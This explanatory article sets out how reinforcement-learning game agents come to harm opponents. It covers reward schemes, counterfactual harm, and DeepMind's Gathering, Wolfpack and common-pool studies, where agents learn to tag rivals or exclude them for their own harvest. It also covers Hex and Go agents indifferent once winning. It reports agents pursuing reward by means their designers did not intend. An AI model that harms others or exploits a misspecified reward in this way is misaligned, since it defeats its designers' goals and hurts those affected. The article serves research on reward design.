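# How game-playing agents trained to win learn to harm their opponents, and how reward design tries to prevent it

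## What do reward, winning and harm mean for an agent that plays games?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trying things out and receiving a number, the reward, after each attempt. Researchers have long tested it on games because games have clear rules and a score, and a computer can play them many times. Programs trained this way have surpassed human experts at Go, chess and poker. Some have also learned to win, or to score, by disabling, ramming or deceiving an opponent. This is good play in some games but something the designers never intended in others. Telling these cases apart requires a fairly exact idea of what the program is rewarded for and what it means to harm another player.

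### How a single agent learns

In the standard description, the agent is the part that learns and chooses, and the environment is everything else. At each step the agent receives an observation of the environment (in a racing game, perhaps the positions and speeds of the cars) and selects an action. One step later the environment returns a reward and a new situation. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action from an observation. In recent systems the policy is usually a neural network, and it often gives each action a probability instead of making one fixed choice, such as 0.7 for braking and 0.3 for swerving.

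Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto explain in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), that the calculation of the reward is part of the environment. The reward defines the task, so the agent must not be able to change it at will. For example, a chess agent's designers decide what counts as a win.

What the agent learns to maximise is the return, which is the sum of all future rewards with later ones counted for less. Writing R for the reward at each step and G for the return from step t onwards:

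Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

The discount rate γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that the designers choose. At γ = 0, only the next reward counts. A reward of 1 that arrives a hundred steps from now adds about 0.37 to the return at γ = 0.99, but only about 0.00003 at γ = 0.9. Putting a rival out of action often brings no immediate reward and brings reward only later, if at all, so an agent with a low discount rate has little reason to learn such a move.

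Nobody tells the agent which actions are right. It finds out by trial and error, and one common method shows how. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, used it to train agents that gather apples in a simple grid world. Each agent keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the return to expect from taking action a in situation s. After acting, it receives a reward r, arrives in a new situation s′, and corrects the estimate:

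Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The term max Q(s′, a′) is the estimate for the best action a′ available in the new situation, and α sets how large a correction to make. Suppose the estimate for some action is 5. The agent tries it, receives a reward of 1, and reaches a situation whose best action has an estimate of 6. With γ = 0.9, the experience suggests a value of 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4, which is 1.4 above the old estimate. With α = 0.1, the estimate rises by a tenth of that difference, to 5.14. Over millions of corrections, actions that lead to reward, even several steps later, acquire high estimates, and the agent picks the action with the highest one.

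The agent also has to try actions that do not look best, or it would never discover anything better than what it learned first. Leibo and colleagues' agents chose every action at random at the start of training, and the share of random actions then fell gradually to one in ten.

### Several players, and playing against oneself

With more than one player, the same loop becomes a Markov game, called a stochastic game in the older literature. Each player has its own observations, actions and reward. The next state depends on the current state and every player's action, so a player's return depends on the other players' policies as well as its own. For example, a driving policy that wins against a timid rival may crash into a wall against a bold one.

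To any one learner, the opponent is part of the environment. The agents in the apple-gathering study learned this way, and none reasoned about what its opponent was learning. The estimate Q(s, a) does not separately track how the opponent fares. For the learner, an opponent blocking the road differs from a rock blocking the road only in what tends to happen next.

Human opponents are slow and few, so in self-play the agent trains against copies or earlier versions of itself. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a general procedure that covers most variants. The training program keeps a population of policies. In each round, it starts a new policy, trains it against opponents drawn from the population, and adds the trained policy to the population. It then measures how the policies do against one another and adjusts how often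 each is used as an opponent in the next round.

Older versions stay in the population to keep training from cycling through the same strategies. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who trains only against the latest opponent learns paper to beat rock, then scissors to beat paper, then rock again. Many larger games contain similar cycles.

Self-play has produced many of the strongest game-playing agents, but an agent trained this way can finish its training without encountering a human player. People follow conventions that are not in a game's rules, and the training includes these conventions only if the designers add them.

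### Three things a reward can pay for

"Trained to win" is a loose phrase. In practice designers use at least three reward schemes, and they are easy to confuse. The first pays only for the result, typically +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. The second pays the margin, the agent's points minus the rival's. The third pays the agent's own points and leaves the rival's out of the sum. Suppose an agent and one rival finish a game with the points in the left-hand column:

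| Final points (agent–rival) | Win-only reward | Margin reward | Own-score reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30–20 | +1 | +10 | 30 |
| 60–50 | +1 | +10 | 60 |
| 60–10 | +1 | +50 | 60 |
| 60–70 | −1 | −10 | 60 |

From the second row to the third, the rival loses forty points and the agent gains none, and only the margin reward increases. Under a win-only reward, hurting the rival helps the agent only if it makes a win more likely, so it adds nothing once the win is certain. Under an own-score reward, the agent gets the same 60 whether it wins or loses, so damage to the rival has no direct value. It can still help indirectly if getting the rival out of the way leaves more points to collect. Harm that earns no reward itself but makes later reward easier to get is instrumental harm. The apple-gathering agents had an own-score reward. They received 1 for each apple and nothing for knocking the other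 player out of the game.

For chess, Sutton and Barto recommend the win-only scheme. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes* they warn against rewarding an agent for subgoals such as taking the opponent's pieces, because it might find a way to take pieces while losing the game. They argue that designers should use the reward to communicate what they want achieved and leave the agent to work out how. This is sound advice for training a strong player, but the designers would object to some of the methods it leaves open to the agent.

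Go is a useful test of the difference between winning and winning by a lot, because points decide the game but the best-known Go programs learned only from wins and losses. Near the end of a game, these programs sometimes make moves that give away points, as one would expect if all wins carry the same reward. *Leela Zero Score* (Pasqualini, Morandin and colleagues, 2022) describes a Go program for a small 9×9 board that learned from the points margin instead, over 1.4 million games of self-play. The program lost 14 of 15 games to a strong amateur, despite holding a clear advantage in several of them. In balanced positions, it repeatedly tried for a bigger lead when a narrow win was available, and lost as a result. It was also weaker than a comparable program that had learned from wins and losses. Fifteen games against one person are weak evidence about a style of play, and Pasqualini and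 colleagues say only that one could argue that the training scheme caused the overreaching.

The result also does not hold for every game. *On the Evolution of the MCTS Upper Confidence Bounds for Trees* (2021) reports a similar comparison for the tile-laying board game Carcassonne, using a program that searches ahead through possible moves and does not learn from one game to the next. The version that used the margin beat the win-only version in 45 of 50 games when it moved first and in 48 of 50 when it moved second. Which scheme makes the stronger player seems to depend on the game and the method, although what each scheme rewards stays the same.

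"Score differential" can mean the gap between two players' scores, as in Go, but *Algorithmic Improvements for Deep Reinforcement Learning applied to Interactive Fiction* (2019), which is about text adventures, uses the term for the change in one player's own score from step to step. The paper says it is customary to use this change as the reward.

The choice of reward scheme also determines whether the players' interests are completely opposed. In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. With two players, a single number can therefore represent both outcomes. *A Sharp Analysis of Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play* (2020) uses this setup, in which one player tries to maximize the number and the other to minimize it. Win-only rewards of +1 and −1 make a two-player game zero-sum, as do margin rewards, but own-score rewards usually do not. For example,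 if two agents gather apples in the same field, the game is zero-sum when each agent's reward is its own harvest minus the other's, but not when the reward is just its own harvest.

That different kind is a mixed-motive game, in which the players' interests partly conflict and partly agree. The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. In Zhang and colleagues' version, each prisoner serves two years if both lie to the police and seven if both confess. If only one confesses, the one who confesses serves one year and the other serves eight. Confessing shortens a prisoner's own sentence by a year whatever the other does, but if both confess, they serve fourteen years in total instead of the four they would serve if both lied.

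In a two-player zero-sum game such joint losses cannot occur, because whatever lowers the rival's return raises the agent's own by the same amount. In a mixed-motive game harm can leave everyone poorer, including the player who started it. (With three or more players even a zero-sum game is less simple: damage to one rival may mostly benefit another.)

### What counts as harm

An opponent can do badly through its own mistakes or bad luck, so a bad result alone does not show that the agent harmed it. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) gives a way to calculate harm. It starts from the most widely accepted account in philosophy, on which an action harms someone if that person would have been better off had the agent not performed it.

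Their opening example compares two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. The first treatment cures 60 per cent of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom die of the disease. The second cures 80 per cent and kills 20 per cent. Both have a survival rate of 80 per cent, so an objective based only on survival rates them equally. But the second treatment harms one patient in ten, because half of the patients it kills would have recovered untreated. The patients who die after the first treatment would have died without it too.

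To put a number on harm one needs a measure U of how well the affected party fares, and a default action to compare with, here giving no treatment. The harm is then the expected value of

max { 0, U(under the default action) − U(under the actual action) }

given what in fact happened. Taking the maximum with zero keeps a benefit to one patient from cancelling a harm to another. Intention plays no part in it. As Richens and colleagues note, an agent can pursue any objective at all and be entirely unaware of the preferences of the person it affects.

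This definition was worked out for one agent taking one action. A game has several players and many moves, so applying the definition to games requires some choices. A natural measure of how well a rival fares is the rival's own return, and the natural default is that the agent leaves the rival alone. Harm in a game then means leaving another player worse off than it would have been had the agent not acted on it. If a car would have finished second but finishes fifth because another car hit it, the harm is three places. If it would have finished fifth anyway because its engine was about to fail, the collision caused no harm.

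Whether an action counts as harm depends largely on the default it is compared with. Suppose Alice does not give Bob a set of golf clubs that would have made him happier. Most people would say that she has failed to benefit him, not that she has harmed him, and a default of giving nothing yields that answer. If Alice is a shop clerk and Bob has already paid, the sensible default is that she hands the clubs over, so withholding them is a harm. On most views, a racing agent that declines to let a faster rival past is like Alice in the first case, because it fails to benefit the rival but does not harm it.

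In a zero-sum game, every good move lowers the rival's return, so it would count as harm if the default were simply "play worse". The words "acted on it" are meant to exclude this. Richens and colleagues offer a way to make such an exclusion precise by counting only the effects that travel along chosen causal paths. For instance, one can count a collision's effects on the rival but not the effects of the finishing order. The same method handles a case in which a third car would have rammed the rival a second later. The first ramming leaves the rival no worse off overall, but it still counts as harm along the direct path.

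Even so, harm by this definition is common in games, and nobody objects to most of it. Capturing a knight in chess leaves the opponent worse off than if the knight had stayed on the board, and a successful bluff in poker also harms the opponent. These harms are part of the game, and players accept the risk of them when they choose to play. An agent that learns to capture knights is doing what its designers built it to do.

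Ramming a rival car to gain a place breaks a norm. The software may allow it, and it may even earn more points, but human drivers and race stewards treat it as foul play, and the designers would have excluded it if they had thought of it or known how. Crashing the opponent's program so that it forfeits is harm outside the game altogether, and winning this way does not show skill at the game. A chess agent can do this only if its actions reach beyond the board, for example through a flaw in the software that passes moves between the players.

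People usually reserve the word "failure" for foul play and attacks from outside the game, largely regardless of how much harm is done. Checkmate ends the game for the opponent but isn't a failure, while nudging a rival's car on a bend is one, even though it may slow the rival by only a tenth of a second. The nudge is a failure because the agent's reward went up while it did something its designers did not want, so the reward poorly described their goal.

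What counts as foul play also depends on the game. Ramming another car is against the rules in a race but is how drivers win a demolition derby. A designer could use the same cars and simulated physics for both, but would have to build the difference into the training, through the reward or the actions available to the agent.

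## What did DeepMind's apple-gathering agents do to each other?

Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's artificial intelligence laboratory in London, called their apple game Gathering. Two agents move around a small grid where green squares represent apples. An agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching an apple, which then disappears and grows back after a set number of steps. Each agent can also fire a beam straight ahead. Two hits "tag" the other agent, removing it from the game for a set time. Tagging itself doesn't change either score, but only the shooter can collect apples while the target is out.

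At each step an agent can move in any of four directions, turn left or right, fire the beam or stand still. It receives a coloured picture of the grid that reaches 15 squares ahead and 10 to either side. Each complete game, called an episode, lasts 1,000 steps.

The agents learned by correcting their estimates Q(s, a), as described earlier. There are too many possible pictures to keep a separate estimate for each, so every agent had a deep Q-network, a neural network that takes in the picture and gives an estimate for each of the eight actions. The networks were small, with two hidden layers of 32 units, or roughly 34,000 adjustable numbers if every unit connects to the whole layer before it. Each agent stored its own last 100,000 steps and corrected its estimates using random samples from them, so old experience dropped out as the other agent's behaviour changed.

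Leibo and colleagues trained the agents for 40 million steps, or 40,000 episodes. To compare the resulting policies, they measured aggression by beam-use rate, the number of times the agents fired divided by the number of steps in which both were in play. The measure is fairly rough because it counts misses as well as hits and leaves out how many apples the target lost. Late in training, the agents also still took one action in ten at random, and one in eight of those would be a shot. If the count includes random actions, an agent that had learned never to fire would still score about one shot in 80 steps.

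### When the agents fired

The researchers varied how long an apple took to grow back and how long a tagged agent stayed out, and trained agents separately under each combination. Agents trained with scarce apples or long removals fired their beams more often than those trained with plentiful apples or short removals. These differences appeared early in training and mostly lasted. When further training did change how often agents fired, it almost always made them fire more.

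Leibo and colleagues call the length of the removal the "conflict-cost", but it penalizes only the agent that gets hit. A longer removal gives the shooter more time alone with the apples, which is presumably why it led to more shooting.

Leibo and colleagues also changed the agents themselves. Agents with a higher discount rate fired more, as expected, since firing brings a benefit only later. But when apples grew back faster than one agent could pick them, even agents with a high discount rate did not learn to attack, because removing the rival would have gained them nothing. Agents that stored a million steps of experience fired less than those that stored 100,000. A larger store holds more experience of the other agent's play, and they suggest that this helps an agent more with dodging than with aiming.

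Agents with larger networks fired more, which was the result that drew the most attention. Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues (2017) add in *Understanding Agent Cooperation*, the blog post that accompanied the study, that this held however scarce they made the apples. They attribute it to attacking being harder to learn than gathering. An agent can pick apples while nearly ignoring its rival, but to hit a rival it has to track the rival's position and line up the beam. A small network may be unable to learn this well enough for attacking to be worth the time.

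### Why larger networks cooperated more in Wolfpack

If that explanation is right, agents with larger networks should cooperate more in a game where cooperating is the harder skill. This happened in Leibo and colleagues' second game, Wolfpack. Two agents play wolves and chase a third player, the prey. When either wolf touches the prey, every wolf within a certain distance receives a reward, which is larger if both are there. The rule is based on the idea that a lone wolf may lose the carcass to scavengers.

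The researchers measured cooperation by the average number of wolves present at a capture. This number rose when the bonus for a joint capture was larger and when wolves could be farther away and still count as present. The wolves learned two ways of hunting together. They either met first and then went after the prey, or the wolf that found the prey waited for its partner. Unlike hunting alone, both require each wolf to pay attention to where the other is.

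| Change to the agents | Shooting in Gathering | Hunting alone in Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|
| Higher discount rate | More | More |
| Larger store of experience | Less | Less |
| Larger network | More | Less |

So a larger network made agents better at whichever behaviour depended on the other player, which was attack in one game and teamwork in the other. This fits the explanation well, though Leibo and colleagues did not test it directly. One could test it by widening the beam until aiming became easy and checking whether small networks then fired as often as large ones.

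Wolfpack is also only a partial counterpart to Gathering. A wolf that hunts alone fails to benefit its partner but does not harm it by the definition used here. When the wolves cooperate, they do so to catch a third player, so more cooperation does not necessarily mean less harm, even in a game this simple.

### Was Gathering a prisoner's dilemma?

Leibo and colleagues also wanted to know what kind of situation the two apple-gatherers were in. A social dilemma is a situation in which the players would do best together by cooperating, but each has some reason not to. Researchers usually write it as a table in which each player chooses once, to cooperate or to defect. There are four payoffs. Each player gets R if both cooperate and P if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets T and the cooperator gets S. The game is a social dilemma when

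R > P, R > S, 2R > T + S, and either T > R or P > S.

The first two conditions mean that mutual cooperation is better than mutual defection, and better than cooperating with a defector. The condition 2R > T + S means that the players cannot do as well by taking turns to exploit each other. What remains is the reason to defect. If T > R, a player gains by exploiting a cooperator, and Leibo and colleagues call this greed. If P > S, a player who expects the other to defect is better off defecting too, and they call this fear. Their examples of the three standard games differ in which of these reasons is present:

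| Game | R | T | S | P | Greed (T > R) | Fear (P > S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Chicken | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | Yes | No |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 | No | Yes |

Whether an agent cooperates in Gathering depends on how it plays across the thousand small choices it makes in an episode, so Leibo and colleagues treated whole policies as the two options. The cooperators were policies that had trained with plentiful apples and short removals and fired little, and the defectors were policies that had trained with scarce apples and long removals. The researchers paired cooperator with cooperator, defector with defector and one of each, and repeated the matches until the average returns settled. Those averages gave them R, P, T and S for each combination of apple regrowth and removal time.

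Some combinations did not meet the conditions for a social dilemma. Most of those that did were prisoner's dilemmas, with both greed and fear. The greed arises because a shooter facing a peaceful rival can take all the apples. When both agents shoot, they tend to take turns tagging each other, so each gets some time alone in the field. A peaceful agent facing a shooter never gets that time and collects less than it would by shooting back, which is the source of the fear. Both terms describe differences between average harvests, and Leibo and colleagues did not look inside the networks for motives.

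The tables also depend on which policies the researchers picked. Comparing agents that shoot a lot with agents that shoot little leaves out every other way of playing, such as shooting only at a rival that comes close. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that cooperativeness is a matter of degree and that any cut-off leaves some policies in neither group. *SocialJax* (2025), a more recent set of test games, also compares trained cooperators with trained defectors, but it needs no cut-off for the number of shots because it sorts agents by the reward they trained on. Its cooperators trained on a reward common to the whole group, and its defectors trained on their own rewards.

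### When the apples can run out

In Gathering, apples always grow back, however many the agents pick. Perolat, Leibo and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, built a related game in which the agents can ruin their own supply. Twelve agents share a larger map, and a bare spot is more likely to grow an apple if there are other apples nearby. The chance is 10 per cent per step with more than four apples within two squares, 5 per cent with three or four, and 1 per cent with one or two. With none, the spot stays bare until the episode ends. A single hit removes an agent for 25 steps and, as in Gathering, changes neither agent's reward.

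An agent that had a small map to itself learned to harvest apples without exhausting the supply. When twelve agents shared a map, they got better at finding apples for about the first 900 episodes and quickly learned not to use the beam, which gained them nothing while apples were plentiful. Then they began picking apples faster than the apples could grow back. At the low point, they collected less than half as many per episode as at the very start, when they moved at random, and the field was bare about halfway through each episode. The harvest recovered from around episode 1,500 because the agents had started shooting each other. They learned to tag rivals over the last few apples, and later even when apples were less scarce. With some agents always out of the game, the apples had time to grow back, and the total harvest rose to slightly above its original level.

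This makes it hard to treat the number of shots as a measure of damage. Each tag harmed the agent it hit by stopping it from picking apples for 25 steps. Yet when Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, the agents frequently used up the apples before the end of the episode. *Gossip Agents* (2026) describes the same sequence in Harvest, a game with the same kind of regrowth rule, and attributes the recovery to agents excluding competitors rather than to voluntary restraint.

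Perolat and colleagues compared tagging and non-tagging policies after 3,000 episodes and found that an agent did better by tagging, no matter how many of the others did. If every agent follows that incentive, all of them tag. But the average harvest was highest when seven of the players did not tag, so the agents' individual incentives led them to tag more than was best for the group.

In another experiment, only one of the twelve agents could fire the beam. It settled in one part of the map, used the beam to keep the others out, and harvested slowly enough for the apples there to last. With exclusive access, it had a reason to leave some apples unpicked, because no other agent would take them. The eleven unarmed agents mostly stripped the rest of the map, and the armed agent collected more than they did.

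Walls made this easier. When all the agents could fire and the map had regions with a single entrance, whichever agent first learned to guard a region took most of the reward for a long time. Its advantage eventually faded if the regions were equally rich, but if one region was richer than the others, the other agents never caught up. Learning first gave no such advantage when the regions had more entrances or the map had no walls.

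### What the press made of it

The Gathering study reached the newspapers in February 2017, and much of the coverage described an agent that became aggressive under pressure. Quartz's *Google’s AI got “highly aggressive” when competition got stressful* compared DeepMind's AI to a person who badly wants to win a game and is at risk of losing it. ScienceAlert wrote that the system turns to aggression when it "feels like it's about to lose". IFLScience later tried to correct the story but still said that each agent's task was to gather more than the other.

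DeepMind's apple-gathering agents were each rewarded only for their own score, so there was no contest to win or lose. Each agent saw an image of the nearby grid but not a running score, so it couldn't tell when it was behind.

Reporters chose the word "stressful", while Leibo and colleagues used "highly aggressive" to describe policies with a high rate of beam use. Quartz reported 40 million rounds of the game, which is a thousand times too many because the figure refers to steps. ScienceAlert's "40 million turns" is closer, if a turn means a step. ScienceAlert also correctly told readers that tagging earns no reward.

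The researchers set the scarcity of apples in advance and compared agents trained in rich fields with agents trained in poor ones. Nobody reported an agent becoming more aggressive halfway through a game. ScienceAlert was therefore mistaken when it described two agents that picked apples peacefully and turned on each other as soon as the apples began to dwindle.

The press dramatized the finding about network size the most. Gizmodo's headline was *Google Test Of AI's Killer Instinct Shows We Should Be Very Careful*. HuffPost ran *Google's New AI Becomes 'Highly Aggressive' To Get What It Wants* and promised insight into the "psychology" of selfish machines. Quartz wrote that more intelligent networks became aggressive more quickly when aggression was advantageous. The researchers had invited some of this by suggesting that one might interpret network size as "cognitive capacity". But both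 sizes of network were tiny, and the larger one made the agents more cooperative in Wolfpack, as most of these articles mentioned.

The agents also lacked abilities that are important in human conflicts. Joel Leibo told Bloomberg by e-mail, in a report TechCentral ran as *When our robot overlords arrive, will they decide to kill us*, that they had no short-term memory and so could not infer anything about each other's intentions. Such an agent cannot take revenge for a shot fired ten steps ago, because what it currently sees includes no record of the shot. It also cannot make a threat or keep a truce. Leibo and colleagues say that their model covers only the part of cooperation that arises "by habit". With only two players, no third party could punish an attacker or refuse to deal with it. Perolat and colleagues had twelve players, but they note that their agents could not bargain or appeal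 to an authority, as people who share a fishery do.

Mike Loukides, a writer and editor at the technology publisher O'Reilly, argued that the experiment showed nothing. In *Artificial intelligence* (2017), he said that nobody should be surprised when an AI fires lasers in a game that allows it, and advised people who dislike the result not to give their AIs guns. He is right that the shooting itself is unsurprising. But his argument does not predict that agents would fire less with a larger store of experience, that a larger network would have opposite effects in two games with similar payoff tables, or that removing the guns in Perolat and colleagues' game would leave the field bare. His objection does point to a real limit, because DeepMind's researchers built the beam and gave it to the agents as one of eight actions. Gathering therefore cannot show whether an agent would find a way to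 harm a rival that its designers had not thought of.

DeepMind's experiment can't show how a different kind of player would behave in Gathering. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Gallego (2026) had two large language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, write programs to play a ten-agent version of the game. All ten agents ran the same program, which the model revised over three rounds. When the model was given only the average reward, it wrote elaborate combat routines that wasted actions. When it was also given measures such as equality and the number of agents still in play, it wrote programs that divided the map into territories and never attacked. In both cases the model was told to maximise the reward per agent. The harvests were almost the same. Gemini's programs gathered 4.58 apples per step without the extra measures and 4.59 with them, while Claude's gathered 3.47 and 3.53.

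## Why does an agent trained on score take up any move that raises it?

The agents in Gathering learned to fire at each other even though a tag earned neither player anything. They learned this because the update that trained them uses the reward that followed an action and the estimated value of the next situation, and has no term for the kind of action taken.

### A shot and a step forward in the same update

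DeepMind had already used the agents' design, the deep Q-network, to learn seven Atari games in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013), and a recent textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), still teaches it. In Gathering, each network gave eight estimates, one for each action, including "step forward" and "use beam". A programmer could have swapped the positions of those two actions in the list before training without changing what the agents would tend to learn.

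Mnih and colleagues used the same network design and settings for all seven games and gave the network no game-specific information. It received only the pictures, the reward, a signal that a game had ended and the list of possible actions, so it could learn only from experience how a button that fires a gun in Space Invaders differs from one that moves a paddle in Pong. It still beat earlier learning programs at six of the games.

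An example with made-up numbers shows how the update works for the two kinds of action. Suppose an agent shares a field with a rival and picks an average of 0.2 apples per step. At a discount rate of 0.99, that adds up to a return of 20, so assume its estimate for every action starts at 20. The agent steps forward onto an apple, receives a reward of 1 and reaches a situation where the best action also has an estimate of 20. The value calculated from this step is 1 + 0.99 × 20 = 20.8. With α = 0.1, the estimate for stepping forward rises from 20 to 20.08.

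Now suppose the agent fires instead and removes the rival. The reward is 0, but the agent will have the field to itself for a while, and the best action in the new situation has an estimate of 24.4. This gives firing a value of 0 + 0.99 × 24.4 = 24.2, so its estimate rises from 20 to 20.42, five times the increase from the apple. The shot's effect on the rival enters the calculation only through the 24.4, which is a forecast of the shooter's own harvest.

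The agent has no such forecast at first. After its first tag, it will probably rate the new situation at about 20, like any other, so the estimate for firing falls to 19.98. Then it picks apples in the empty field at twice the usual rate, and the estimates for being alone there go up. From then on, a shot that leads to such a situation raises the estimate for firing. DeepMind's agents learned from a store of past steps, so training could also return to that first shot later and raise its estimate.

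Each agent saw itself as blue and its opponent as red. It could hardly have learned to aim without being able to tell the two apart.

### When a tag pays

Whether firing has the highest estimate depends on how many apples an agent gains by tagging its rival and how many it forgoes to do so. The figures in this example are illustrative, not DeepMind's. Apples appear at 0.4 a step, and two players who leave each other alone pick 0.2 each. One player can pick at most 0.5 a step, so a player alone in the field gets all 0.4. To tag its rival, an agent spends 5 steps aiming instead of picking. The rival is then gone for 25 steps.

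The agent loses 0.2 apples on each of the 5 steps it spends aiming and gains an extra 0.2 on each of the next 25. With discounting:

cost = 0.2 × (1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + γ⁴)

gain = 0.2 × (γ⁵ + γ⁶ + … + γ²⁹)

At γ = 0.99, tagging the rival loses the agent about 1.0 apples and gains it about 4.2, so the agent does much better by tagging. At γ = 0.8, most of the gain comes too late to count for much, and the tag is a net loss of about 0.35 apples. The gain and loss are equal at γ of about 0.87. If 2 apples appear per step, both players are already picking as fast as they can, so removing the rival gains the agent nothing and wastes 5 steps.

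| Apples per step | Discount rate | Gain | Cost | Net gain to the shooter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.99 | 4.2 | 1.0 | +3.2 |
| 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.67 | −0.35 |
| 0.8 | 0.99 | 2.1 | 2.0 | +0.15 |
| 2.0 | 0.99 | 0 | 2.5 | −2.5 |

(The last column comes from unrounded figures.)

This matches much of what Leibo and colleagues found. Their agents fired more when they discounted the future less (the default discount rate was 0.99) and when a tagged rival stayed out longer. When apples were very plentiful, even the agents that discounted the future least did not learn to attack. In the example, removing a rival for 5 steps or fewer would gain the agent less than it lost by aiming, even at γ = 0.99. The effect of network size also fits, if agents with small networks aim badly. An agent that had to give up 20 steps of picking for each tag, instead of 5, would gain about as much as it lost.

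The example fits the real game less closely on scarcity. Below 0.5 apples a step, what an agent gains by shooting and what it gives up shrink together, so in the example it has no more reason to shoot at 0.1 apples a step than at 0.4. In the real game, an agent with no apple in reach gives up nothing by aiming, which may be why agents shot more when apples were scarce. The example also treats a tag as a single decision, whereas the researchers measured how often agents fired.

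The update ignores the rival's loss, as the row for 0.8 apples a step shows most clearly. Two peaceful players would each pick 0.4 apples a step. After a tag, the shooter can pick only 0.5, and the rest go to waste. The tag gains the shooter about 0.15 apples and loses the rival about 8, with both figures discounted at the same rate. An agent trained on its own score would still learn to fire if its estimates were accurate enough to detect so small a gain.

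### When one player's gain is the other's loss

The harm in these examples is instrumental: the shooter would do just as well if the rival wandered off by itself. In a two-player zero-sum game, the rival's loss is worth something directly. If V is the return each player can expect from situation s, then

V(s) for the rival = −V(s) for the agent

and there is no separate question of whether harm is useful: lowering the rival's prospects is the objective itself.

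A margin reward makes the apple field a zero-sum game. In the rich field, which supplies 2 apples a step, two peaceful players pick 0.5 each, so both have a reward of zero. A player who aims falls behind by 0.5 a step for 5 steps, then pulls ahead by 0.5 a step for the 25 steps after the tag. At a discount rate of 0.99, the net gain is about 8.1, whereas the same tag lost 2.5 under an own-score reward. The beam, the apples and the learning rule are unchanged. A designer who switched from own score to margin, perhaps to make the agents more competitive, would have given them a reason to shoot even in a field with more apples than they could pick.

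What playing well means is less obvious when the result depends on who the opponent is. Littman, in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (1994), takes his answer from game theory, which is to judge a policy by the opponent that makes it look worst. For each situation, the agent looks for the action probabilities π that do best against the most damaging reply o:

V(s) = max over π of [ min over o of Σ π(a) · Q(s, a, o) ]

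Here Q(s, a, o) is the expected return when the agent takes action a and the opponent takes action o in state s. In rock-paper-scissors, the solution is to play each move with probability one third, which no opponent can beat on average. In this calculation, the agent prepares for an opponent that will do as much damage as the rules allow.

Littman tested this on a small football game played on a four-by-five grid. A player who tries to move into the other's square loses the ball, so a good way to defend is to stand where the attacker wants to go. He trained two agents with the rule above and two with ordinary Q-learning, then froze each one and trained a new challenger to beat it. The ordinary Q-learning agents won no games against their challengers, while the other two won 35 and 37.5 per cent. Ordinary Q-learning settles on one fixed action in each situation, and in this game a defender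 can always block a predictable attack. The challengers learned those blocks from the reward for winning alone. Blocking is a fair part of this game, but a foul that worked as well would have earned the same reward.

### Once the win is safe

An agent rewarded only for winning, by contrast, has no reason either to harm its rival or to hold back once its win is certain. Suppose a gatherer receives +1 for finishing ahead and −1 for finishing behind, and it leads by 50 apples with 30 steps left. Its rival can pick at most 15 more, so the gatherer will receive +1 whether or not it fires at its rival. Its choice will depend on small errors in its estimates of each action's return.

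This indifference appears in board games such as Hex, in which two players take turns filling cells on a board, each trying to connect their own two sides. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022) examines Hex players trained with AlphaZero, a DeepMind method that combines self-play with a search through possible moves. The winner received +1 and the loser −1, with nothing extra for winning quickly. Even at the end of its training, the main agent in the study played in cells that could no longer affect the result in a quarter of the tests designed to check for this. The researchers also had it play 100 games from a position it was certain to win, and it took more moves than necessary in 49 of them. MoHex, an older Hex program, finishes such games promptly because its programmers gave it a rule to do so.

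A Go program trained only on wins and losses can give away points because its reward does not depend on the margin. *SAI* (2019) compares one such program, Leela Zero, with SAI, which its developers had set to aim for high scores. Two strong amateurs reviewed 20 unlabelled wins by each program, looking for moves by the winner that were clearly not the best. They found none in 18 of SAI's games and none in 11 of Leela Zero's. Leela Zero's training rewarded neither keeping points nor giving them away, so its late moves were not generosity towards a beaten opponent, though they might look like it.

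Designers who want an agent to pursue a larger margin of victory have to reward it for doing so. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) describes KataGo, a Go program that receives a bonus for the size of its lead. Its developer added the bonus partly to make the program more useful to people analysing their games. The bonus levels off as the lead grows, so the program gains little by gambling on a very large win. Such a bonus also gives the program some incentive to keep taking points from an opponent who has already lost.

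Complete indifference is probably rarer than this suggests. A lead is seldom perfectly safe, and if a rival still has a 1 per cent chance of coming back, an agent can gain a little by removing that chance. Discounting has a similar effect because it makes earlier wins worth more. Littman's football players had a discount factor of 0.9, so a win ten steps away was worth 0.35 and a win five steps away 0.59. A harmful move that ended the game sooner would therefore raise the return even if the agent was going to win anyway.

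### Moves that training never finds

An agent can only take up a move that it has tried. Q-learning is mathematically guaranteed to reach the correct estimates, but Littman notes that this guarantee requires the agent to try every action in every situation infinitely often, with corrections that shrink slowly enough. No real training run does this. The guarantee also fails when two agents learn at once, because each is learning about an opponent that keeps changing. Littman says that training two Q-learners against each other has no mathematical justification and that both can stop learning too early, although the approach has sometimes worked very well.

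An agent acting at random is unlikely to find a long sequence of actions. If it picks among eight actions, it will produce a particular run of five about once in 33,000 tries, or about 1,200 times over the 40 million steps that DeepMind's agents trained for. A particular run of ten comes up about once in a billion tries, so the agent would most likely never produce it. The real chances are lower still, because the share of random actions falls during training. An agent can learn a long manoeuvre if its parts already bring some benefit, since it can learn those first. If the benefit comes only at the end, the agent may finish training without discovering the manoeuvre. Firing the beam was a single action, which made it easy to find, although the agents still had to learn to line up two hits.

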